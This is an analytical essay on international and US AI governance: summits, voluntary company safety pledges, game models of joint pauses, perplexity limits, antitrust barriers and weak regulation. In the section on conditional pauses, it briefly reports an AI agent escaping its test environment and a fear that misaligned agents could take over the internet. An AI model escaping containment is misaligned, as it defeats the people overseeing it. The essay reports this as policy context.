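The American refusal to sign in Paris may have mainly affected the next summit's text. In New Delhi, governments recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation", much closer to what Vance had asked for in Paris. But India had its own reasons to prefer a text about growth, so the refusal may not have caused the change. If it did, a country with little to lose from having no deal got wording it preferred by waiting, as bargaining theory would suggest, though wording was all it could gain.

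### What carried on regardless

Britain and the United States both announced government institutes for testing advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley summit. Days after refusing to sign in Paris, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both kept testing models. Each government funds and directs its own institute, so neither depended on the summits' success.

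The Bletchley governments also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In Seoul they resolved to support further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and the second came out in February 2026. The report may be the most useful thing the summits produced, and it requires very little of governments beyond naming experts.

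In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make rules. The United States opposed the panel, but the Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The first dialogue, in Geneva in July, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The summit series will also come to Geneva, on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

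The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. Governments that join must make sure that their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and they need not apply the treaty to national security. The treaty is legally binding, but no court enforces it, though governments that join must report on what they have done.

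US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Around a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline can work without enforcement because each side gains if the other doesn't mistake an accident for an attack, though it works less well for incidents that one government would rather hide.

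### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own threshold.

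The companies kept their Seoul promise to publish safety policies fairly well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before Seoul, so the pledge required nothing new of them. But Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, within days of the Paris summit, which is hard to explain without the pledge. By March about 12 of the 20 signatories had published something, though xAI called its document a draft and didn't finish it until August.

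Companies were slower to keep promises that interfered with their releases. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that several of them agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing models. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute access to models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

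In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, but did not publish a safety report for it until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

Later pledges have committed companies to less. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that companies made two voluntary commitments in New Delhi, to share aggregate data on how people use AI and to test models better in different languages. Neither commitment would stop a company from releasing a model.

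Seven months later, on 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards among the terms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

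### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic made the strongest promise of any leading AI company. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were racing ahead. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to regular public reports on risk. Time reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

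The cost argument predicts this, since pausing would have cost Anthropic far more in 2026 than when it made the promise. But the old policy had some effect while it lasted. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it switched on stricter safeguards as the policy required. Those safeguards were inconvenient, but much less so than a pause would have been. Nobody knows whether the company would have kept its promise to pause, because it never had to.

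Other companies had earlier written exceptions into their commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers before going further. It also says that the principles may change, and that it will be open about when and why.

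By 2026, then, the leading companies' promises to hold back depended on one another.

### When "I will pause if you do" holds

Suppose two companies each decide whether to race or to pause for a year. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3, because they have time to make their models safer and neither loses its place in the market. If both race, each gets 1. If only one pauses, it gets 0, and the other company's payoff depends on how dangerous its own models are.

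| What the company does | What the other does | Payoff if racing alone wins the market | Payoff if racing alone is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Pauses | 4 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Pauses | Races | 0 | 0 |

The pledge "I will pause if you do" fails if racing alone wins the market. Each company gets a higher payoff by racing, whether the other pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by pausing.

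If racing alone is dangerous, a company that is sure the other will pause prefers to pause too. Suppose instead that it thinks the other will pause with probability q. Pausing is then worth 3q on average, and racing 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so it should pause if q is more than one half. Below that it races, even if both companies sincerely prefer a joint pause.

A promise alone does little to raise q, because a company that secretly planned to race would make the same promise. It would still want the other company to pause, since it would then get 2 instead of 1. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. Each company therefore needs evidence of what the other is doing.

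A pause is harder to start when more companies must join it. If a company has three rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of pausing, the chance that all three pause is about 51%, just enough for the company to pause too. With four rivals, the chance falls to about 41%, and the company should race.

Two companies that choose every year whether to pause or race can sustain a pause even when racing alone wins the market, much as repeated choices can sustain an arms limit. If both companies race for good once one cheats, cheating benefits a company only if it values a payoff next year at less than a third of the same payoff this year. Most businesses are more patient than that, but one that expects the race to be decided within a year or two may not be.

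It is hard to tell whether AI companies would prefer a joint pause to winning alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned AI agents could take over the internet. Anyone who believes that about their own models should prefer the joint pause. OpenAI has already paused training and testing of its most capable models without waiting for anyone else, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an agent escaped its test environment. That was a short pause for a specific fault, so it is weak evidence about a long one.

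The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) observed in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November. This is a reasonable point about incentives, but a company that gave up its funding while rivals kept theirs would be pausing alone, which is the worst outcome.

Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and the evaluator METR has begun work there. Such evaluations are the right kind of evidence for raising q, but they have gaps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted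 most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. A rival deciding whether to pause therefore has to take METR's word for much of the evidence.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank. As with arms limits, evaluators can still help without the threat of punishment if each side mainly needs reassurance. Otherwise, they help only if they expose cheating quickly.

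### The proposal for agreed limits

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as a person choosing between four equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Companies would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

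OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Their proposal lacked the three things that would separate the deal from the default. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or describe what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

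Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. Much of current models' capability comes from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to write code or solve science problems by trial and error. A limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into that second stage. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game.

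Companies could game a limit on how low a model's perplexity may be. They normally want to show a low perplexity, but under the limit they would want to show a high one, and it is easy to make a model look worse than it is. They would also have to test on the same text, since any model does better on simple or familiar writing. An outside evaluator with enough access could deal with both problems.

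Perplexity still has advantages over computing power as a basis for limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called it a good candidate for one measure among several, and quoted a METR researcher who thought it better than computing power because much recent progress comes from using the same computing power more efficiently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests also tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. None of these is a limit yet either.

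In those two weeks, however, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, even though he acknowledged that doing so would give competitors a clearer view of where the company stood. Anthropic then did the same. An "if you do" promise is supposed to start this way, with one company taking a small step at some disadvantage to itself and another matching it.

### Antitrust law

Competition law makes it harder for AI companies to agree to limit or slow their work. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less or to release better products more slowly is close to the clearest kind of violation. People who lose money because of such an agreement can sue for three times their losses.

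Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's essay. They claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to Amodei, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. The claim is difficult to prove because courts usually want evidence of an agreement, and competitors do not break the law merely by watching each other and doing the same thing. In September, no company had accepted a specific limit.

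Good intentions would be a poor antitrust defence for AI companies that agreed to slow down. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society had forbidden its engineers to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that agree to go slowly also deserve some suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to conspire in this way.

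Antitrust law is a particular problem for conditional promises. A company that pauses for its own reasons is safe, but if it says "I will pause if you do", it has made an offer, and a rival that accepts may have made an agreement. The condition that makes the promise work also creates the legal risk. In the worked example, suppose the risk of being sued lowers each company's payoff from a joint pause by 0.5, to 2.5. When racing alone is dangerous, a company should then pause only if q is above two thirds, instead of one half.

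Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies can discuss safety limits. Few competition lawyers and campaigners support the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse and proposed rules that would allow safety talks without an exemption. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about it in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver.

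Altman seems right about much of that work, since companies can publish their test methods and loss figures without agreeing on anything. Pachocki's version, in which each company adopts the limits separately, would also be easier to defend than a signed pact. But a binding limit on how fast several competitors may improve their products would need some antitrust protection. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to sue, though that would not stop private suits like the one in September. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements that give companies a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies during the pandemic. The cleanest solution would be a statute that sets the limit, since complying with it would not be a conspiracy.

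### When a pledge becomes law

Critics who call voluntary pledges empty have good evidence from other industries. American chemical companies started a safety programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which a gas leak at a pesticide plant in India killed thousands. For years the programme had no penalties. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were cutting their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. The programme seems to have attracted companies that needed to improve their reputations.

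Some AI pledges have become enforceable because lawmakers copied them. As of 2026, California's SB 53 requires large developers to have the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul in 2024, and the state can fine a developer for not following its own framework. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice asks for much the same. The Seoul pledge made SB 53 easier to pass, since companies could hardly say they were unable to do what they had already promised.

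A company pledge can lose its government backing. Seven American companies promised the Biden White House in July 2023 to test their models and share information on risks. That October, the president ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, leaving each company to decide what to test and report.

Consumer law offers another way to enforce company pledges. In the 1990s, American websites generally did not have to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC treated a company that broke its own policy as having deceived its customers. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle a case about privacy promises. A company that advertises a safety commitment and ignores it could face a similar claim, and state attorneys general have already brought such claims against OpenAI.

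This kind of enforcement gives companies a reason to write less, since they may have to answer for every sentence. A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks is only as strict as those frameworks, which companies can usually rewrite. Lawmakers can prevent this by setting minimum requirements, but these are harder to pass than a duty to publish.

In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including outside audits and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards them. Officials are also considering whether to give the White House accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). If they do, they will start from terms that the six companies accepted when nobody could enforce them.

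## Who gains when talks fail

Whether someone gains from failed talks depends on what the outcome is compared with. Suppose negotiators had never returned after their talks collapsed in April 2026. Compared with the proposed deal, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants in the EU would have lost 16 months to prepare. Compared with its ideal, which may be no duties at all, it would have lost even if the talks had succeeded. Compared with the law a year earlier, it would have lost nothing, because the August deadline was already in the Act.

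The most useful way to judge who gains when talks fail is to compare the outcome with the deal on the table, because that deal is what the parties gave up. Nearly everyone loses from nearly every outcome when it is compared with their ideals, and a comparison with the year before mixes the effects of the failure with everything else that happened. For instance, American AI companies had more legal duties in late 2026 than in late 2025, but whether Congress's inaction hurt them depends on which bill failed to pass. They lost a lot when the 2025 moratorium on state laws failed, but may have lost nothing when the FRONTIER Act stalled in the summer of 2026, because that bill came with new federal duties.

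The AI industry is also too broad to count as a single winner or loser. A company that trains the largest models, a start-up that builds a chatbot on one of them and a bank that uses the chatbot have different duties under most laws. A rule that burdens one can help another.

### The advantage of existing policy

The best general evidence on who wins comes from Washington around the year 2000. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues for four years. They chose the issues by asking a sample of lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, so these include obscure disputes over Medicaid payments as well as the fight over trade with China. They grouped the 2,221 advocates into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same result on an issue.

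Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. By then, it had changed significantly on 27 issues and modestly on 13.

The richer side did not reliably win. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. Wealthy groups attract wealthy opponents and often ally with poor groups. Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying. For example, banks already earned fees on government-guaranteed student loans, so they only had to prevent a change.

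Baumgartner and colleagues found that money had a stronger effect when they compared each side's resources with its opponents'. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raised defenders' chance of keeping a policy for two years from 76% to 94%, and challengers' chance of getting some change from 17% to 32%. The White House mattered more than money. Defenders had an 88% chance of keeping a policy for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and 29% when it was.

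American AI companies have the defenders' advantage wherever federal law requires little of them, because they only need to stop a bill. They don't have it when they want to remove state laws. In 2025 they were the challengers and lost twice, the second time even though the president had publicly called for a single federal standard. They were also challengers in Brussels, where the default was strict, but there they won a delay within nine months, proposed by the Commission.

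The study is old, covers only the US federal government and may understate the power of the strongest groups. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) reconciles it with political scientist Martin Gilens's finding that the positions of a small top tier of groups do influence which policies the government adopts. Both findings can be true if total spending on the two sides cancels out.

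### What differing laws cost

Companies' main complaint about Congress's inaction is the cost of complying with many state laws, but the best-known estimates do not measure that cost. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, warned that state rules could lead to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. They applied the projected effects of Colorado's original AI Act to the whole country. Their figures therefore estimate the effect of one strict law nationwide, and a single federal law modelled on Colorado's would have the same effect. Colorado has since replaced the act.

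Official estimates have a similar limitation. California expected its rules on risk assessment to take each business 120 hours in the first year, and its rules on automated decisions 240 to 360 hours. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, called such estimates notoriously unreliable and asked three chatbots to make their own. Two estimated 400 to 580 hours for the risk assessment, but the chatbots' estimates are hardly better evidence. All these figures are for one state's rules.

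Canadian data come closer to measuring how much work differing rules create. *SCITUS* (2026) covers 15 organisations that each had to satisfy about four jurisdictions. Complying with them separately took 192 to 256 hours per AI system, although 60–70% of the documents' content overlapped. If the work overlaps as much as the documents do, an organisation that could reuse it would need roughly half as many hours. The remaining hours would come from the rules themselves, and a single national law would not remove them. The sample is small, ten of the 15 organisations were public bodies, and the paper proposes a common framework, which these figures make more attractive.

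It is still unknown who gains in the United States. A trade group for app developers that opposes the patchwork of state AI laws conceded that the patchwork's full economic impact "remains uncertain", according to S&P Global.

The burden also varies a lot by subject. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in this year's sessions. Most bills never become law, so that number overstates the burden. Close to 100 of the bills concerned chatbots, and at least a dozen of those passed. Even a dozen chatbot laws are awkward to comply with, because a company cannot always satisfy them all by following the strictest. Washington requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who mention self-harm. By Engine's account, Tennessee makes it a felony to knowingly train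 an AI to provide emotional support.

### Large firms and small ones

Much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size, so large companies bear it more easily. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the strictest version of the Act's rules on general-purpose models then under negotiation. The estimate was about €0.8 million, or 1.34% of the investment, for a model trained with 10²⁴ computing operations, and about €1.4 million, or 0.07%, for one trained with a hundred times as many. The Future Society was campaigning for strict rules, but it assumed Californian salaries and a failed first evaluation, both of which raise the estimate.

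Smaller companies that make high-risk systems face a heavier burden. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that bringing a system into line with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000, or add as much as 17% to development costs, and says such costs give companies a reason to look for ways around the law. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had a similar effect. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* describes a study of 61 countries, which found that companies heavily exposed to the EU market lost an average of 8% of their profits after the law took effect. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT providers showed no significant decline. Rules that raise costs for every company can therefore give large companies an advantage over smaller rivals.

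State laws on frontier models avoid this problem by leaving out small companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that under New York's RAISE Act, a firm that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) again used chatbots, which estimated that complying with an earlier, more demanding draft would take each developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At the $100 an hour that California assumed for lawyers, even the higher figure comes to about $280,000, which is less than 0.06% of $500 million, the revenue at which the act's heavier duties begin.

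So the failure to pass a federal law adds little paperwork for frontier developers. A start-up with a companion chatbot has more reason to complain, but most of the federal bills of 2026 would not have helped it much. The July FRONTIER Act, for example, would have left state laws protecting children in force.

A postponement also favors companies that did not prepare over those that did. A European company that spent €400,000 to be ready by August 2026 gained little from the delay, while a competitor that did nothing kept its money. If companies expect another delay, fewer will prepare for December 2027.

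### The Brussels effect

When talks fail in one place, rules from another may fill the gap. Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide, and governments sometimes copy them, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect.

A company has reason to follow an EU rule everywhere if that costs less than running a separate version for the rest of the world. This is likely for general-purpose models, since a developer that has tested and documented a model for Europe has already done that work for other markets. It is less likely for high-risk systems, because a company that sells hiring software in Germany and Brazil, for example, can do the EU's paperwork only for its German customers.

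The evidence of the EU's influence on AI developers is mixed. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that chatbot providers still use the GDPR's terminology in their privacy policies, but that the AI Act has left "only faint traces" there. Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the Act explicitly, in a supplementary document. But privacy policies are an unlikely place to find evidence of safety testing, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models had begun only in August 2025. Most of the large American developers signed the EU's code of practice, which is better evidence. Several of them already had safety frameworks, however, so it is hard to tell how much the EU changed.

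Few governments have copied the Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found that only Peru had done so and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Critics quoted in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) doubt that European rules suit poorer countries, whose economies, social norms and capacity to enforce rules differ. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes an alternative view of the Act as one approach among several that governments can learn from.

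A similar effect inside the United States looks stronger. New York rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the remaining differences. Illinois then built on the same template. OpenAI, which had opposed earlier bills of this kind, endorsed the Illinois one and called the process "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country. This gives people in states with no AI law some protection.

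### Competition between governments

Governments may also want their rules to differ. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue in *AI regulation* (2025) that governments use rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to promote national interests, while companies try to capture the rules for themselves. This forces a choice between the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move to wherever the rules suit them best, and the risk of fragmentation, in which they have to meet different rules in every country. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, but think the stakes are high enough to push many governments towards isolation instead.

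How much a country gains from lax rules when talks fail depends on what the rules apply to. The AI Act covers anyone who sells in the EU, so a company can't escape it by moving its laboratory to Texas. A limit on training or research would apply where the work takes place, so a company could escape it by moving. Failed talks on training or research limits therefore favour countries that want to attract laboratories.

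A country that attracts AI work by relaxing its rules may not keep the gain. Suppose two countries each host AI work worth 10, and either can attract 3 from the other by relaxing its rules. If one relaxes, it has 13 and the other 7. If both do, each still has 10 but with laxer rules, and only the companies have gained. European politicians already feel this pressure. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes leaders who called for a pause in the AI Act because they feared that a lightly regulated United States would leave them behind.

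### Rules that change by standing still

Policy drift, in which a law's effect changes though its text does not, can also determine who gains from a stalemate. New York's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In December 2023, The Future Society counted no commercial model above that level and only two above 10²⁵. As developers use more computing power, a fixed threshold like this covers more models.

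But developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ next year and 0.6 × 10²⁶ the year after, which would put the new model outside the law. If more of the danger came from firms that build agents on other companies' models, the law would also cover less of it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) argues that the AI Act and two widely used voluntary frameworks are "being outrun by the frontier" because they only partly cover general-purpose systems and AI agents.

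Open-ended laws can instead come to cover more over time. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, years before ChatGPT, and it now shapes chatbots' privacy policies. Laws against negligence and deception aren't specific to any technology, so they cover more of what AI does as companies hand it more tasks. A stalemate over new rules may thus leave the public with more law on ordinary harms and less on the most capable models.

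Drift also affects what a later reform can achieve. Suppose a rule on the 0-to-10 scale starts at 4 and loses half a point a year, with veto players at 3 and 6 and an agenda setter who wants 10. For the first two years nobody can change it. After three years it has fallen to 2.5, and the player at 3 will accept nothing above 3.5, so reform cannot restore the original rule. After six years it is at 1, and the same player will accept up to 5. People who want strict rules may therefore get a stricter law by letting the old one decay, but the public has less protection in the meantime.

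### When a weak rule is worse than none

A thin deal can leave people less safe than no deal, even if it overrides no existing law. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how with a model of two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The game has these steps:

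1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model and chooses how safe to make it.
4. The specialist can make it safer, and then sells the product.

Revenue rises with the safety of the final product. Each company pays for the safety it adds, and each extra unit costs more than the last. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

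In the simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and a company that adds an amount x pays x². If the generalist and the specialist share the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 without regulation, for a total safety of 0.5. The generalist won't add less, because the specialist would still add only 0.25 and the product would earn less.

If the law sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone, the generalist can stop contributing, because the specialist has to do all the work and still earns just enough to stay in business. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and the lowest minimums in that range reduce safety the most.

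| Minimum for specialist | Minimum for generalist | Safety of the product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | None | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 | None | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this kind, as long as each company gets some of the revenue, there is always a weak minimum for the specialist that backfires. A minimum at or above the unregulated level of safety cannot backfire. The last row shows that minimums for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. A promise alone could not have achieved this, because once the generalist had done its share, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it promised. This may be one reason some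 AI companies ask for regulation.

The model assumes that customers pay more for safer products. That is reasonable when the risk is a medical chatbot making mistakes, but much less so when it is an AI system helping a stranger build a weapon. If customers don't pay for a kind of safety, companies provide little of it without regulation, so a weak rule can't reduce it much.

Most current law avoids this problem. The AI Act imposes duties on both kinds of company, and the state frontier laws apply to the generalists. Congress could still create the problem by overriding the frontier laws while leaving light duties on the firms that build on the models. Large developers would gain from that deal, but their customers and the public could both be better off if it failed.

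### Gains and losses by actor

The table compares failure with the deal on offer in four cases. In the European case, it assumes that talks never resumed after April 2026. It leaves out New START, where the only offer was to keep the main limits for another year. The brackets give the basis for each entry, and the entries that rest on judgement are the easiest to dispute.

| Actor | EU: no delay to the high-risk rules | US: no FRONTIER Act (July version) | No protocol on autonomous weapons | No agreed limits on frontier AI |
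|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Lose a little, since their duties on models apply anyway (Act's text) | Unclear: no federal audits or suspensions, but several state laws (bill's text) | Gain slightly from freer sales to armies (judgement) | Lose if they would all rather pause together than race (game model) |
| Small developers | Lose most, up to €400,000 per system (estimate) | Little change, since the bill covered only large developers (bill's text) | Gain slightly if they make drones (judgement) | Lose a chance to catch up (judgement) |
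| Firms that use AI | Lose a little, as their own duties start sooner (Act's text) | Little change (bill's text) | Little change (judgement) | Gain better tools sooner (judgement) |
| The public | Gains protection sooner, though without finished standards (Act's text) | Loses a federal power to suspend dangerous models, keeps state laws (bill's text) | Loses clearer limits on attacks, though Russia says these weapons can spare civilians (judgement) | Gains better tools sooner, at greater risk (judgement) |
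| Regulators | Gain powers sooner, but many are not ready (lawmakers' account) | Federal officials gain no new powers, and states keep theirs (bill's text) | Little change, since each country still reviews its own weapons (treaty text) | Have no common limit to enforce (judgement) |
| Military powers | Little change, since the Act exempts military AI (Act's text) | Little change (judgement) | Keep their freedom, but so do their rivals (votes and statements) | Lose if they would all rather hold back together than race (game model) |

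## How actors change the default

A party that would do badly if talks failed can argue for better terms, or it can change what happens without a deal. It might pass a law somewhere else, start a lawsuit, or sell a product before anyone regulates it.

### When moving the default pays

In Nash's model, when the parties are dividing money, a move that raises a party's own default by a and lowers the other side's by b is worth (a + b) / 2 to that party. If both sides think the move has a probability p of working, it is worth making only if p × (a + b) / 2 is greater than its cost. For example, a lawsuit might cost a company 2 to bring and cost the other side 6 if it succeeded. With a 50% chance of success, the suit would improve the company's terms by 1.5, which is too little to justify filing it, but with an 80% chance it would improve them by 2.4, which is enough.

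The new default must also be hard to undo. Suppose a regulator who wants the strictest rules, 10 on the 0-to-10 scale, can change a rule alone. The legislature can overturn the change, but only if its two veto players, who prefer 3 and 6, both agree. The rule stands at 4. If the regulator raises it to 6, the legislature can't lower it, because the player who prefers 6 would veto any change. If the regulator raises it to 8, both players would rather have 6, so the legislature can lower it.

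### Deals that become the next default

Every lasting deal also changes the default, because most laws stay in force until someone changes them. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) traces the formal study of this kind of bargaining, in which each deal sets the next default, to a 1996 paper by David Baron. In Baron's model of a majority-rule legislature, policy on a single issue eventually settles at the median legislator's preferred policy. Until then, legislators choose proposals partly to limit what their successors can do.

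In the agenda-setter example, the median voter is at 5, the default is 1, and this year's setter, who wants 10, could pass a 9. Suppose that whatever passes becomes next year's default, and that an opponent who wants 0 will write next year's proposal. With a default of 9, the opponent could pass a 1. With a default of 5, the opponent could change nothing. If a setter's loss is the square of the distance from their ideal, passing a 9 gives this year's setter a loss of 1 now and 81 next year, while passing a 5 gives a loss of 25 each year. The setter therefore does better over the two years by passing a 5, with a total loss of 50 instead of 82, although a 9 would pass today.

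When several players have a veto, the same concern can stop a deal altogether. Suppose a legislature is considering an emergency limit on training AI models after a serious accident, and two parties must both agree to adopt or repeal it. This year the cautious party would gain 4 from the limit and the industry's allies would gain 1, so both want it. Next year, when the danger has passed, the cautious party would still gain 3, but the industry's allies would lose 3.

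| Choice this year | What happens next year | Total for the industry's allies | Total for the cautious party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent limit | The cautious party vetoes repeal | 1 − 3 = −2 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| No limit | The industry's allies veto a new one | 0 | 0 |
| Limit that expires after a year | The industry's allies veto renewal | 1 | 4 |

The industry's allies want a limit today but refuse a permanent one, because they would be stuck with it if the danger passed. They would accept it only if they thought the danger was more than two-thirds likely to last. Both parties prefer a temporary limit to none.

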